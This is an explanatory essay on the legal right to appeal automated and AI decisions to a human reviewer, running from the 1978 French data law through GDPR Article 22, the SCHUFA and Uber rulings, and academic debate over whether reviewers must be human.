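# The right to appeal to a human against an AI decision: what it requires and whether it should be law

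## What it means to appeal to a human

A right to appeal to a human against an AI decision applies when software refuses, penalises or shuts out a person, and it lets them ask for a review by someone with the power to change the result. Lenders, employers, insurers, benefit offices and online platforms leave some decisions about people to software. The European Union and some American states have written versions of the right into law, and many more governments have endorsed it in guidelines on AI ethics. French legislators wrote an early version in the 1970s, before modern AI, to deal with ordinary computer files.

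A refused loan application shows most of what the right involves. A woman applies for a loan, and the lender's software fetches her credit file, a credit reference agency's record of her past borrowing. The file shows a missed payment. She paid on time, but another company wrongly reported the payment as missed. The software refuses the loan within seconds, and nobody at the lender reads the application.

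Her refusal is an automated decision, meaning a decision about a person made by software. The term applies whether the software uses a simple rule (such as refusing anyone with a missed payment in the past year), a statistical score or an AI model. Decisions can also be partly automated. In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) gives the example of a bank employee who decides on a loan after seeing an AI system's assessment of the customer's credit. The employee's part is human involvement, which comes before the decision takes effect, whereas human review comes afterwards, when the person affected asks for it. The difference matters legally because many laws grant an appeal only against solely automated decisions, in which no person had a meaningful part.

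### Five entitlements

The applicant could be entitled to five things, which are easy to confuse because a good appeal process uses all of them.

1. To be told that a machine decided. Otherwise she may suppose that a loan officer weighed her application, and she will have no reason to look up the rules on automated decisions.
2. To get reasons. If she learns that the refusal rests on a missed payment in March, she knows which record to dispute. If she learns only that she did not meet the lender's criteria, she can do little except insist that she pays her debts.
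3. To give her side. She sends the bank statement that shows the payment leaving her account.
4. To have a person review the outcome. Somebody at the lender reads the statement next to the credit file and can replace the refusal with an offer.
5. To have a wrong outcome put right. She gets the loan on the terms she would have had, and the false entry disappears from her file.

A lender can grant some parts of an appeal and withhold the rest. It can explain a refusal fully but decline to hear any reply, or accept an applicant's bank statement through a web form and feed it to the same software. It can also have a person review the decision without any duty to correct it. Bygrave (2000) concluded in *Minding the machine* that, under the EU's first rule on automated decisions, an organisation facing a successful objection only had to review critically the criteria behind its decision, not change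 them.

She also needs two corrections. The lender can reverse its refusal on appeal, but the agency holds the credit file, and the next lender's software will find the same missed payment there. Correcting the file requires a right to correct data, which is usually a separate right against a separate organisation.

### Three forms of a right to human decision

*The right to human decision*, a paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), distinguishes a right to appeal, by contesting an AI decision before a human reviewer, from a right to opt out of AI decision-making and have a human decide instead, and a right to exclude machines entirely from particular kinds of decision. According to the paper, the African Union, Canada, China, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, the United States and Uruguay have all endorsed a right to human decision, though the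 public has paid little attention.

American state laws now come close to illustrating all three, and Elliott (2026) describes several of them in *Every customer should have the right to reach a human*. From January 2027, a Colorado law will let consumers appeal by requesting human review after an algorithm makes a consequential decision against them. Also from 2027, California's privacy rules will require businesses to let consumers opt out of automated systems for significant decisions, unless the business offers an appeal to a human who can overturn the decision. Elliott calls this exception a loophole, and it does let the company choose which form of the right a Californian gets. California also bars health plans from denying care based solely on an algorithm, but this doesn't fully exclude machines, since software may still inform the licensed professional who makes the decision.

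The choice of form would matter a great deal to the loan applicant. An opt-out mainly helps people who expect trouble, and she had no reason to expect any, because as far as she knew her file was clean. Keeping machines out of lending might not have helped her either, since a loan officer would have seen the same missed payment in her file and could well have refused her too. An appeal, which is the subject here, comes after the refusal, when she has a reason to check her file and can bring in a document that nobody had the first time.

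### Reaching a person in customer service

A right to reach a human at a company is different from a right to appeal an AI decision to a human. Elliott's main example is Amy Pollick, who contacted PayPal in the summer of 2026 after hackers emptied her account. PayPal's automated assistant could not process her request and offered to connect her to a person. She typed "Yes" four times, and each time the assistant repeated the offer. In August 2024 the White House had promised a rule that would let customers reach a person by pressing a single button, but the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which was meant to write the rule, never did.

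Such a rule might have freed Pollick from the loop, but it would have done little for the loan applicant. She can perhaps telephone her lender and quickly reach a friendly agent, but the agent only reads the refusal off a screen and has no power to change it. She could win an appeal without speaking to anyone, by submitting a form and her bank statement, so long as a person with the authority to change the decision reads them and decides.

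*Data Justice in Practice* (2022), a guide for developers, lists human review and human contact as separate rights. People may contest a decision that an AI system made or informed and demand that a person review it, with no stated exception. They may also choose contact with a human being rather than a robot, unless competing legitimate grounds override that choice. Elliott would bring the two rights closer together by giving people like Pollick a right to human review, especially when their money is involved. But on his account the assistant failed to pass on her claim rather than rejecting it on its merits, so it is not obvious what a reviewer would have reviewed.

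### From the French law of 1978 to the GDPR

The right has its legal roots in France. The final text of the French data law, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), became law on 6 January 1978. Article 2 barred courts from basing any decision that involved appraising human conduct on automated processing that profiled the person. Public bodies and private companies could use such processing for these decisions, but not as the sole basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and to contest the data and reasoning behind automated results used against them.

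A French borrower could therefore dispute both a wrongly recorded missed payment and the reasoning that made it count against her. If she disputed an entry in her file, Article 36 put the burden of proof on the organisation holding it, unless the information had come from her or with her agreement. Article 38 required that third parties who had received the false information be told of any correction, unless the national data commission granted an exemption. But Articles 2 and 3 did not specify who should hear a challenge to the decision.

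Few countries followed until the EU's 1995 data protection directive required all member states to legislate. Bygrave traces the rule to two worries stated by the European Commission, which drafted it. In 1990 the Commission feared that people would lose the ability to influence institutions that judged them solely on their "data shadow". In 1992 it added that a computer's result looks objective, so a human decision-maker may give it too much weight and abdicate responsibility.

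According to the Commission's 1992 commentary, a lender could grant loans on an automatic score alone, but if the score was negative, the lender had to safeguard the applicant's interests, for example by deferring a final answer until it had made a "flesh and blood" study of the case. Such a study is very nearly what the applicant with the wrongly recorded missed payment needs, and it would have come before the refusal became final.

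The final directive was vaguer. Article 15 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated personal aspects such as creditworthiness (Official Journal of the European Communities, 1995). Companies could still make such decisions in connection with a contract, provided that they granted the person's request or had suitable safeguards. The article did not mention the flesh-and-blood study. Its one example of a safeguard was "arrangements allowing him to put his point of view". Bygrave presumed that those responsible for the decision would have to consider that point of view before making a final decision, but he had to infer this from the rule's purpose.

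Related provisions exist outside EU law. According to the Oxford Institute for Ethics in AI's *A Right to a Human-to-Human Interaction*, the Council of Europe's modernised data protection convention and the African Union's convention on cyber security and personal data both include the right not to be subject to automated decisions with important consequences.

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) replaced the directive and has applied since 2018. Its Article 22 keeps the general rule against solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The article is worded as a personal right, but Levitina (2024), in *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act*, interprets it as a prohibition, so that a person must normally take part before the decision takes effect.

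The text may change. On 21 October 2026, the Council of the EU announced in a press release, *Digital rulebook*, that the member states had agreed a position on simplifying data protection rules. White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* reports that this position is the Council's starting point for negotiations with the other EU institutions, so it has not changed the law.

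### What Article 22(3) gives the applicant

Chapter III of the regulation, *Rights of the data subject*, sets out the exceptions to the general rule and their safeguards. An organisation may leave a significant decision entirely to software if this is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has given explicit consent.

Article 22(3) covers the contract and consent cases. The organisation must take suitable measures to protect the person's rights, freedoms and legitimate interests. As a minimum, it must let the person obtain "human intervention on the part of the controller", put forward their own point of view and contest the outcome. Where a law authorises the automated decision, that law must set out its own safeguards, which Article 22(3) does not specify. This is probably why *Your rights in relation to automated decision making,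 including profiling*, the Irish Data Protection Commission's plain-language summary, which covers all three exceptions together, says only that the safeguards "may include" human intervention.

If the lender relies on the contract exception, the applicant is entitled to human intervention, the regulation's term for human review. PANELFIT, a project that produced guidance on data protection, draws on the EU regulators' guidelines in stating that the reviewer must have the authority and capability to change the decision, and should assess all the relevant data, including anything the applicant adds. An employee who merely confirms that the software refused the applicant does not meet that standard.

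The review is "on the part of the controller", the regulation's term for the deciding organisation, so the reviewer acts for the same lender that turned her down. She does not get an outside judge under this paragraph of the regulation, and as Levitina points out, she has no influence over how good the reviewer is.

The right to express her point of view lets an applicant submit her bank statement to correct a factual error. An applicant who really had missed a payment could also use the right to explain that she was in hospital that week.

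The right to contest lets her go beyond comment and ask for a different answer. The paragraph does not specify whether a person must hear that challenge or whether software could. Levitina argues that it must be a person, since another automated system could not logically be the final judge of an automated decision. This seems the better reading because the same sentence grants human intervention, but it is an inference from the text.

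Notice and reasons come from Articles 13 to 15, which require the lender to disclose that it uses automated decision-making and to give meaningful information about the logic involved. Article 16 covers correction of the credit file, which is the responsibility of the agency that keeps it. Article 22(3) does not specify the result of the appeal. If the reviewer reads the bank statement, accepts that she paid on time and then refuses her again because her income is too low, the lender has still given her everything Article 22(3) lists.

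## Why the reviewer should be a human, and the case against

The loan applicant needs somebody to read her bank statement and reverse the refusal. An AI model can now read a bank statement, compare it with a credit file and write her a polite letter, so it is fair to ask why the lender should have to use a person. Article 22(3) requires human intervention but gives no reason. Several of the usual reasons support an appeal of some kind, but fewer support a human reviewer in particular.

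### Four arguments for a person

The most practical argument for a human reviewer is that a person can consider facts that software cannot. Software works only from the inputs its designers chose, but some cases depend on other facts, which the person affected often knows. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq, 2020) discusses the case of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who could not get federal housing assistance because an automated background check had wrongly flagged her. The error was discovered only when one conscientious person looked into the result.

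The premise about software is weaker than it was, since a lender can now have an AI model read whatever an applicant sends. A new fact also may not count, even if a person notices it. An empty road matters if the law requires drivers to go at a reasonable speed, but not if it sets a limit of 50 miles an hour. Huq argues that many official decisions follow fixed rules like this, so unexpected facts don't affect them. The argument is therefore strongest for open standards, such as whether someone can afford a loan.

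Another argument for a human reviewer is that someone who suffers a serious loss deserves an account from whoever is responsible for it. Software cannot be held responsible, because nobody can usefully blame or dismiss it, so a person must be responsible for the decision. *AllotNet* (2026), a paper on software for allocating humanitarian aid, makes this a rule. The system can queue cases for human review, but "it may not reject anyone on its own", and a human whom people can ask for reasons makes the final decision.

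But the lender answers for its decisions whether or not an employee reviews them, and naming a reviewer might make it harder to establish who is responsible. Diakopoulos (2026), in *Arguing with AI*, draws on research into dozens of real disputes over AI systems and lists blaming human operators among the ways organisations avoid responsibility. However, a reviewer can add an account of the particular case. The lender's engineers never looked at this applicant, so they can only explain why a missed payment counts against borrowers in general.

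Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, start from the premise that in a democracy, people who judge others should be open to the same judgement themselves. A juror can look at a defendant and think "there but for the grace of god". A machine never stands trial, so they argue that its verdict would lack something even if it were correct. Their main example is the criminal jury, and they would accept robot jurors once robots could also be defendants.

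A follow-up paper, *Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice* (Henderson and Brennan-Marquez, 2023), calls this a deontic reason, one about how people ought to treat each other whatever the consequences. It would hold even if machines became better than people in every measurable way. The paper also argues that the ability to swap places makes mercy possible, and that mercy is central to a humane legal system and cannot be automated.

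Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023), in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*, disputes the opening premise. He argues that role reversal matters because it serves further ends, which a legal system with machine judges might achieve in other ways. Huq separately objects that mercy is a poor basis for a right, because officials show it at their own discretion and nobody is entitled to it.

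The argument is also weaker for lenders than for courts. A juror exercises public power on behalf of fellow citizens, whereas a credit officer applies company policy. An officer who was once refused a loan herself may read the file more carefully because of it, but turning down the applicant is still hardly an act of self-government. The argument applies better to a benefits tribunal.

The remaining argument comes from procedural justice research associated with the psychologist Tom Tyler. People judge an authority by how it treats them as well as by what it decides. If they can put their side to someone neutral who gives reasons, they are more willing to accept a decision against them. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, applies this to AI and argues that accuracy cannot win the same acceptance, because even a correct outcome looks arbitrary to people who cannot tell why the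 system produced it.

This argument for a human reviewer also assumes that only a person can provide such a hearing. Abiri's own proposals include plain-language letters of reasons, published timelines and an impartial second look, and software could supply at least some of these. People may still feel better treated by a human, and *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research in which they rated human judges as fairer than AI ones. But The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* (2024) suggests that such preferences may fade. Researchers have also disputed Tyler's finding that fair treatment makes people more likely to obey the law. There is also a moral worry, because an appeal that leaves a wrongly refused applicant content but without her loan has still failed her.

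### The due-process case

American constitutional law is a more settled starting point. In the 1960s New York City stopped John Kelly's welfare payments without a full hearing. He and others sued, and the Supreme Court ruled in their favor in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), as the lecture slides *Contestability and Law* recount. The principle is that government must give people a chance to be heard when it takes away something important. *Challenging the Machine* applies this principle to government AI. It says that, across a wide range of decisions, the Constitution requires that people be able to learn why the government is deciding against them and to challenge the decision in a way suited to their capacities and circumstances.

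The Constitution does not give the loan applicant a hearing, because her lender is a private company. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) proposes filling that gap with an individual right to contest AI decisions, modelled on due process but adapted to the digital age. Its examples of important AI decisions include loans and university admissions. American proposals at the time concentrated on governing whole systems in advance. Kaminski and Urban want the individual right as well as this governance, so they don't have to show that appeals work better than audits.

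They also distinguish four basic designs for such a right, based on two choices. The law can set precise rules or looser standards, and it can grant procedural or substantive rights. A procedural right might entitle the applicant to a reply within 30 days, while a substantive one might entitle her to a fresh offer if the refusal rested on a false record. Article 22(3) is closer to the loose, procedural design, since it requires general steps and guarantees no result.

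Due process strongly supports a right to appeal, but it is less clear that it requires a human reviewer. Huq concedes that it is arguably hard to make sense of a "hearing" without a person who listens or reads the written submissions. But he thinks it far from obvious that an algorithm could never supply the process the Constitution requires outside jury trials. He quotes Judge Henry Friendly's warning that each extra safeguard uses limited resources, and that at some point the cost substantially outweighs the benefit.

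### Huq's case for better machines

Huq, a law professor at the University of Chicago, writes about decisions by the state, particularly on welfare, bail and sentencing. He considers several grounds for a right to a human decision and concludes that none justifies it in general.

Huq begins by arguing that people and machines do not differ consistently in transparency. Neural networks are hard to follow, but nobody has direct access to a caseworker's thoughts either, and people often cannot explain how they reached a conclusion. Courts have elaborate rules for testing human testimony, and engineers can test a model by methods such as changing one input at a time to see whether the outcome changes. Human decisions also suffer from bias and inconsistency. In one study Huq cites, the relevant facts explained only about a third of the outcomes in asylum decisions.

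He also doesn't accept that a person necessarily treats people with more dignity than a machine does. In a busy welfare office, a powerful stranger may rank a claimant within minutes, go over her failings and perhaps take a dislike to her. Some claimants might well prefer a machine that doesn't judge them.

His main argument is that a human reviewer will catch some of the machine's mistakes but will also overturn some correct decisions, so the total number of errors may rise. He points to federal sentencing, where until 2005 judges had to follow guidelines that worked much like a simple algorithm. After the Supreme Court made the guidelines advisory, differences between judges rose sharply, almost doubling in some places, and some studies found wider racial disparities too. He draws the same lesson from studies of probation officers who overrode risk scores.

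Huq argues that human review would still do damage if only people who lost could ask for it. "Elizabeth Taylors", whom the system judged correctly but who have a good story, would appeal alongside the Catherine Taylors, whom it misjudged. Wealth, education and social class would probably be better predictors of who appeals than the merits of the case, and a reviewer cannot tell the honest from the dishonest without effort. Mistaken generosity also hurts people, because a benefit paid to an undeserving claimant could have gone to someone in need.

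He therefore tentatively proposes a right to a well-calibrated machine decision. At a minimum, the system must not rely on flawed training data and must meet the industry's common performance standards. It should also respect due process, privacy and equality, though he says more work is needed on what this involves. If the software keeps missing a relevant fact, the organisation should add that fact for everybody instead of correcting decisions only for the few people who complain. On this view, we should ask whether a flawed system classified Taylor, not whether it got her case wrong. Criminal courts similarly accept some wrongful convictions by requiring proof only beyond reasonable doubt.

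Lobel (2024) shares much of this impatience in *Automation Rights*. She is puzzled that lawmakers want to require a human in the loop despite significant evidence that automation works well in fields such as health care, finance and public administration.

### Replies to Huq

The obvious reply is that a well-calibrated system can still get Taylor's case wrong, leaving her with no housing assistance and no remedy. An audit might find that the system makes few mistakes, but that wouldn't help her. Huq can answer that reviewing her case takes time away from improving the system. But he also accepts that individual reviews, alongside audits, may help to diagnose systemic problems. If twenty applicants send in proof that the same company misreported their payments, the lender learns of an error in its data that an audit of the model could easily miss.

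His evidence about overrides also fits some appeals badly. The sentencing judges gained discretion over all their cases, whether or not anyone had pointed out a mistake. An applicant who attaches a bank statement to an appeal gives the reviewer information that the first decision lacked, and the reviewer mostly has to compare two documents. A fixed rule doesn't settle such an appeal either, because the applicant accepts the rule and disputes the record. Huq's worry about dishonest appeals has more force when the reviewer must judge a claim that is hard to check, such as a story of hardship.

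Solove and Matsumi (2023) give a different reply in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans*. They argue that decisions about people involve special moral and emotional considerations, so showing that humans are badly flawed isn't enough to show that machines would do better. Huq partly agrees, since he would keep machines out of decisions with an ethical component. The remaining dispute is about how many decisions have one. Checking whether a claimant's income is below a limit probably doesn't involve an ethical component, but deciding whether she had a good excuse for missing an appointment probably does.

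Huq also sets a demanding test by asking for a general justification. Shany (2023) examines how advocates and lawmakers have justified new human rights, and finds that they usually relied on moral claims, analysis of a problem and broad political support. A legislature could similarly require human review of benefit refusals, because reviewers can correct them, without showing that every machine decision needs human review.

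Adam-Prassl (2026), in *The Right to a Human Decision*, supports neither position. He agrees that the existing European right has failed on both accuracy and dignity, but he wants to replace it with other ways of fostering human agency, including human involvement before, after and above the loop. An appeal comes after the loop, so one can accept his criticism of token human involvement and still want a person to hear appeals.

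### A second AI that reviews better than staff

Suppose the lender tests a second AI model on past appeals and finds that it makes fewer mistakes than the staff. The model reads everything an applicant sends and has the power to reverse a refusal. *Conceptualising Contestability* (2021), an analysis of policy submissions on how people should be able to challenge algorithmic decisions, notes that the reviewer in existing processes is always human, but that if AI can make decisions, it might also review or remake them.

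European law may even allow an appeal without a human reviewer. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) points out that if the GDPR's safeguards can be invoked separately, someone could contest a decision without asking for human intervention, and the organisation could then issue a new decision with no human involved. Levitina reads the law as requiring a person to hear the challenge, which would rule this out. Even if the safeguards are separable, the applicant could insist on a human reviewer by also invoking her right to human intervention.

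The argument from facts fails here because the example assumes that the AI handles new facts better. The argument from procedural justice holds only as long as people feel unheard by a machine. The argument from role reversal is as strong as before because it never relied on accuracy, though it was already weak for a private lender. The argument from responsibility is weaker, since somebody must answer for the reviewing system but need not read every appeal. Diakopoulos argues that AI systems should not judge challenges to themselves, and using a second model avoids this objection only if that model is independent of the first. If both models rely on the same credit file, the second will reject the applicant for the same reason as the first.

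Huq's argument is the stronger one here when the dispute is about a checkable fact. An applicant shouldn't have to wait three weeks for a person to confirm a correction that software could make in a minute. A sensible compromise would apply the rule in *AllotNet* to appeals, so that the second AI could grant an appeal on its own but would have to pass any appeal it would reject to a person. Huq could still object that staff will sometimes wrongly overrule the AI, and the lender would need to measure how often that happens.

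### A human reviewer who relies on an AI summary

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada that would keep a human reviewer for rulings on unemployment benefits but have software read the evidence. The plan is meant to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes. An AI tool would analyse the hearing transcript and the documents and recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim. A human referee would then sign the decision if they agreed with it or revise it if they didn't. The state's employment department would investigate any discrepancy.

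This set-up pushes a busy reviewer toward agreeing with the AI, since agreement takes only a signature and disagreement starts an investigation. It invites automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output when other evidence should make them doubt it. Huq wrote in 2020 that strong evidence of this bias with machine learning was still lacking. Later measurements of reviewers' performance are relevant to that question.

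The case also shows how hard it can be to say who decided. *The right to human decision* warns that the line between human and AI decisions is not always clear, and that hybrid decision-makers will blur it further. Huq argues that no decision is purely a machine's, because people choose the training data and design the model. He concludes that a right to a human decision makes sense only as a claim about timing, under which a person must exercise judgement after the software has classified someone. The Nevada referee does act after the software, but can exercise little judgement in five minutes.

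The argument from facts fails if the summary omits the fact that matters. A reviewer who reads "applicant disputes missed payment" and never opens the bank statement cannot notice what it proves. The reviewer who signs the decision is formally responsible for it, but cannot give a real account of evidence that only the software examined. The argument from role reversal is also weaker, because the reviewer could one day be in the applicant's position but has barely looked at it. The applicant may not get a real hearing, and she would probably resent that if she found out.

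A human reviewer can still use AI, and a summary that helps them find the right page among 300 may improve the review. The reviewer should be able to open the original evidence, have time to do so, and face no penalty for disagreeing. Diakopoulos cites two further conditions from Veluwenkamp and Buijsman: access to the reasons that are supposed to justify the output, and authority to act on them. Without these conditions, Huq's complaint about costly and useless process is fair. Matthew Thomas and Katie Miller, two academics quoted in *Conceptualising Contestability*, take the stricter view that the right to human review should apply whenever AI has assisted, even if a person made the final decision. Taken literally, that would allow another appeal after any AI-assisted appeal, so at some stage a person would have to work from the evidence itself.

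### An appeal about the rule

An applicant who accepts every fact may still dispute a decision. Diakopoulos gives the example of a bank that refuses a loan because the applicant's debts are too high relative to her income. The explanation is that her debt-to-income ratio exceeds a threshold, and the justification is that lending above it would break the bank's responsible-lending policy, which protects borrowers from debts they cannot afford. She can dispute the explanation by showing that the bank has her income wrong, or accept the figures and dispute the justification by arguing that a norm of fair lending should override a policy that looks only at the ratio.

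A more accurate reviewer does not help with that second kind of dispute, because there is no agreed right answer against which to measure accuracy. The argument from new facts does not apply either. Huq's own view that machines are unsuited to ethical judgements favours a human reviewer here. Role reversal is especially relevant, because it matters whether those who set a threshold would accept it if it applied to them. So is responsibility, because the applicant wants someone to defend the policy or change it. The procedural justice argument still applies, but a polite hearing from someone who cannot change the policy may only make her angrier.

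That caveat is a serious problem for human review as organisations usually imagine it. A credit officer can check an income figure but will rarely have the power to change a lending threshold. The loose, procedural right that Kaminski and Urban describe gives the applicant little here, because it lets her object but sets no standard that the bank must meet. A substantive right against unfair lending rules would give her grounds to challenge the threshold.

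She may also need a group's help. Diakopoulos notes that groups such as unions and public-interest organisations can bring more resources and information to a challenge than an individual can, and keep up pressure for longer. *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* goes further and calls for group rights to contest AI systems. Abiri wants appeals to lead to remedies that fix rules as well as outcomes. If the rule stays the same, a sympathetic reviewer can only make an exception for her, and the next applicant with the same figures will get the same refusal.

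## Which decisions carry the right

Most laws that grant a right to appeal limit it to decisions that are both solely automated and significant. A decision that doesn't meet both requirements can't be appealed under those laws, even if it was plainly wrong. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, set out the conditions for Article 22 in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). They include the easily overlooked requirement that there be a "decision" at all.

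The GDPR does not define "decision", and the CJEU reads the word broadly. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), reads it more narrowly. Its draft guidance on automated decision-making, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), counts an outcome as a decision only if it involves some evaluation of personal information. If a business decides in advance which payment cards it accepts and its system rejects the rest, the ICO considers that a human made the decision. But a lettings platform that analyses someone's rental history, landlord ratings and payment behaviour before blocking a lease does make a decision about that person.

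This could exclude the loan applicant. Her lender's software evaluates her if it calculates a score from her whole file, but if it just refuses anyone who missed a payment in the past year, the lender could argue that its managers made the decision when they wrote that rule. The ICO probably doesn't intend this, since it lists the automatic refusal of an online credit application among its examples of significant effects. But the draft gives no test for how simple a rule has to be to be excluded, and a false record does as much damage under a simple rule as under a complicated score.

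### What counts as significant

A decision is significant if it has a legal effect on someone or affects them to a similar degree. Legal effects are fairly easy to recognise. The ICO's examples include refusing a visa or housing support, working out a tax bill and issuing a fine. A recital to the GDPR (an explanatory paragraph that accompanies the rules) gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application and online recruitment without human intervention as examples of similar effects. The ICO tells organisations to consider how far a decision affects someone's finances, work, health, education, housing or reputation, among other things. A bank's decision to freeze an account it suspects of fraud can qualify, but a streaming service's programme recommendations typically do not.

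The test concerns the effect on a particular person, but an organisation has to apply it in advance to thousands of people. A £200 cut in a credit limit may not matter to one customer but may cause another to miss a rent payment. The ICO advises organisations to apply the safeguards to everyone unless they are confident that they can tell which people a decision will seriously affect. A company that judges significance by its typical customer will deny the safeguards to those with the least money to spare.

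People can also miss out on the right when harm builds up through many small decisions. A single ride offer hardly matters to an Uber driver, but the software that allocates rides and sets the payment for each one largely determines what the driver earns. In the 2026 Dutch collective claim *Stichting WIE International v Uber BV en Uber Technologies Inc* (Rechtspraak), a foundation argues that both processes breach Article 22. If the court looked at each ride separately, Uber could plausibly answer that no single decision had a significant effect. The ICO's guidance supports considering the combined effect, since one of its examples of a significant effect is an algorithm that sets a factory worker's pay shift by shift.

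The UK has a narrower test for decisions in police and other law-enforcement work. Under the amended *Data Protection Act 2018*, such a decision is significant only if it has adverse effects. This will rarely matter, because few people appeal against favourable decisions, though a partly favourable one could lead to a dispute.

### A person before the decision or after it

A decision is solely automated if no human is involved in making it, even if a human can review it later. In one of the ICO's examples, a bank's decision on whether to offer a customer a higher credit limit is solely automated because software makes it in real time and an employee looks at the case only if the customer challenges the result.

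Human involvement and human review are easy to confuse because lawyers often call both "human review". *Humans in the lead* (2026), by the London public-sector technology body LOTI and the law firm Shoosmiths, uses the term both for something that helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and for a task that data protection law requires. This report uses "human review" only for the required task and "human involvement" for the other role.

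Meaningful human involvement in a decision removes the right to a review, so an organisation can avoid having to offer an appeal by adding an employee to the process. The cheapest way to do this is to have someone click "approve" on whatever the software recommends.

An employee's rubber stamp should not remove the right to appeal. The EU's data protection authorities stated in 2017 that human involvement must be meaningful, "not a token review", as Rijo (2026) recounts in *Explaining automated decision-making*. But the organisation is the first to judge its own process. If it decides that its employee's click is meaningful, it won't offer an appeal, and the applicant cannot see how long anyone spent on her file. She may have to complain to a regulator or go to court to get a review that she should have received on request.

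The test also excludes people whose cases a human considered carefully. Suppose a loan officer reads the applicant's file closely and refuses her over the same false entry. Because the officer's involvement is meaningful, Article 22 gives the applicant no appeal, even though nobody at the lender has seen her bank statement. Under the law, human review before a decision substitutes for a hearing afterwards, which works poorly when the record is false.

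She may have other routes to human review. LOTI and Shoosmiths point out that wider data protection law, or the rules that bind public bodies, still require human review of many decisions outside Article 22. These duties help a benefit claimant more than someone dealing with a private lender, because some of them apply only to public bodies.

### When a credit score is the decision

A lender refused a loan to a woman in Germany, called OQ in the court papers, after it received negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. She asked SCHUFA for her data and asked it to erase some entries that she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her what her score was and outlined how it calculated scores, but it cited trade secrecy and refused to disclose the factors it used or their weights. It added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions.

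If that argument had succeeded, SCHUFA would have made no decision and so would have owed OQ none of the safeguards. The lender had made a decision, but it might not have been able to explain her score, because lenders generally don't know how an agency arrives at its scores. The administrative court in Wiesbaden therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

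In December 2023 the CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. The judges relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refused consumers with an insufficient score a loan "in almost all cases". If Article 22 covered only the lender's final step, they reasoned, companies could circumvent it by dividing the work between them.

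Under the ruling, the decision is the step that settles the outcome, even if a person acts after it. If a score determines a bank's refusals, the score is the decision, and it is made without human involvement even when an employee signs every refusal. The CJEU also treated Article 22 as a prohibition that applies without individuals having to invoke it, and Levitina reads it the same way. An agency in SCHUFA's position therefore needs one of the exceptions before it can score people in this way, and it must provide the safeguards that go with that exception.

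This helps the loan applicant, though awkwardly. If the lender refused her because of an agency's score, she could ask for a human review at the agency, which also holds the false record. But the agency cannot give her a loan, so she would have to take her corrected score back to the lender and apply again.

It is also unclear how strongly a lender must rely on a score for the right to apply. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, the CJEU took its description of lenders' habits from the referring court. Other courts will have to establish the facts for themselves. A lender that refuses 98% of applicants with low scores is surely covered, and one that refuses 40% probably isn't, but a lender that refuses 75% could dispute this for years. The judgment adds to the doubt by referring in one place to a lender that "draws strongly" on a score and in another to a score that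 plays a "determining role", which sounds like a stricter test.

### Uber's symbolic reviews

On 4 April 2023, eight months before the SCHUFA ruling, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered what happens when a company does have people checking its software. It decided three cases about drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. *Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) analyses the judgments. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts because it had concluded that they were committing fraud. Those drivers could no longer work through the app and lost a great deal of income, according to WageIndicator's summary of one of the cases, *April 2023*.

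Uber argued that it kept a human in the loop. Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court rejected this defence and found that, on the facts, the reviews were "only a symbolic act". Because the judges looked at what the employees contributed, a company cannot take its decisions outside Article 22 just by showing that employees were involved.

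In SCHUFA, the CJEU asked how much the software's output determined the result, and in the Amsterdam case the Dutch judges asked how much the people contributed. A token reviewer should fail both tests, because the output determines everything when the reviewer adds nothing. But the drivers had to take a large company to an appeal court to establish this, and few people who lose an account or a loan will do that. Regulators can act on their behalf, and Rijo notes that Uber was fined €825 million in 2026 over automated decisions under Article 22.

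### The British definition

British legislators have now written the idea into the UK's version of the GDPR, *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), as a new Article 22A. Under that article, a decision is solely automated "if there is no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision rests on profiling, the automated evaluation of a person's characteristics. A later review cannot count, because the human must be involved in taking the decision.

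More now depends on this definition in the UK than in the EU. Since 5 February 2026, British law has generally allowed organisations to leave significant decisions to software if they offer safeguards, including human review. Stricter rules remain for sensitive data such as health records. Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance* quotes the ICO's description of the change as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A finding that a decision was solely automated may make it unlawful in the EU, but in the UK it usually gives the person a right to appeal. A UK organisation that passes off a token check as real human involvement therefore denies that person the main protection the law still offers.

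Article 22D also lets the Secretary of State change what the definition covers without a new Act, through regulations that Parliament must approve. These can declare that certain kinds of case do or do not have meaningful human involvement, and can set what counts as a similarly significant effect. A minister could use them to close the gap, for instance by declaring that bulk approvals never count as involvement, or to remove the right from large numbers of job applicants by declaring that a recruiter's click is enough.

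The ICO's draft guidance explains what makes human involvement "meaningful". The person needs the authority to change the outcome and enough training to understand the system's logic and limits. They should consider the relevant data, and they must act before the organisation applies the decision. They have to do this for every decision, because spot checks leave some decisions with no human involvement.

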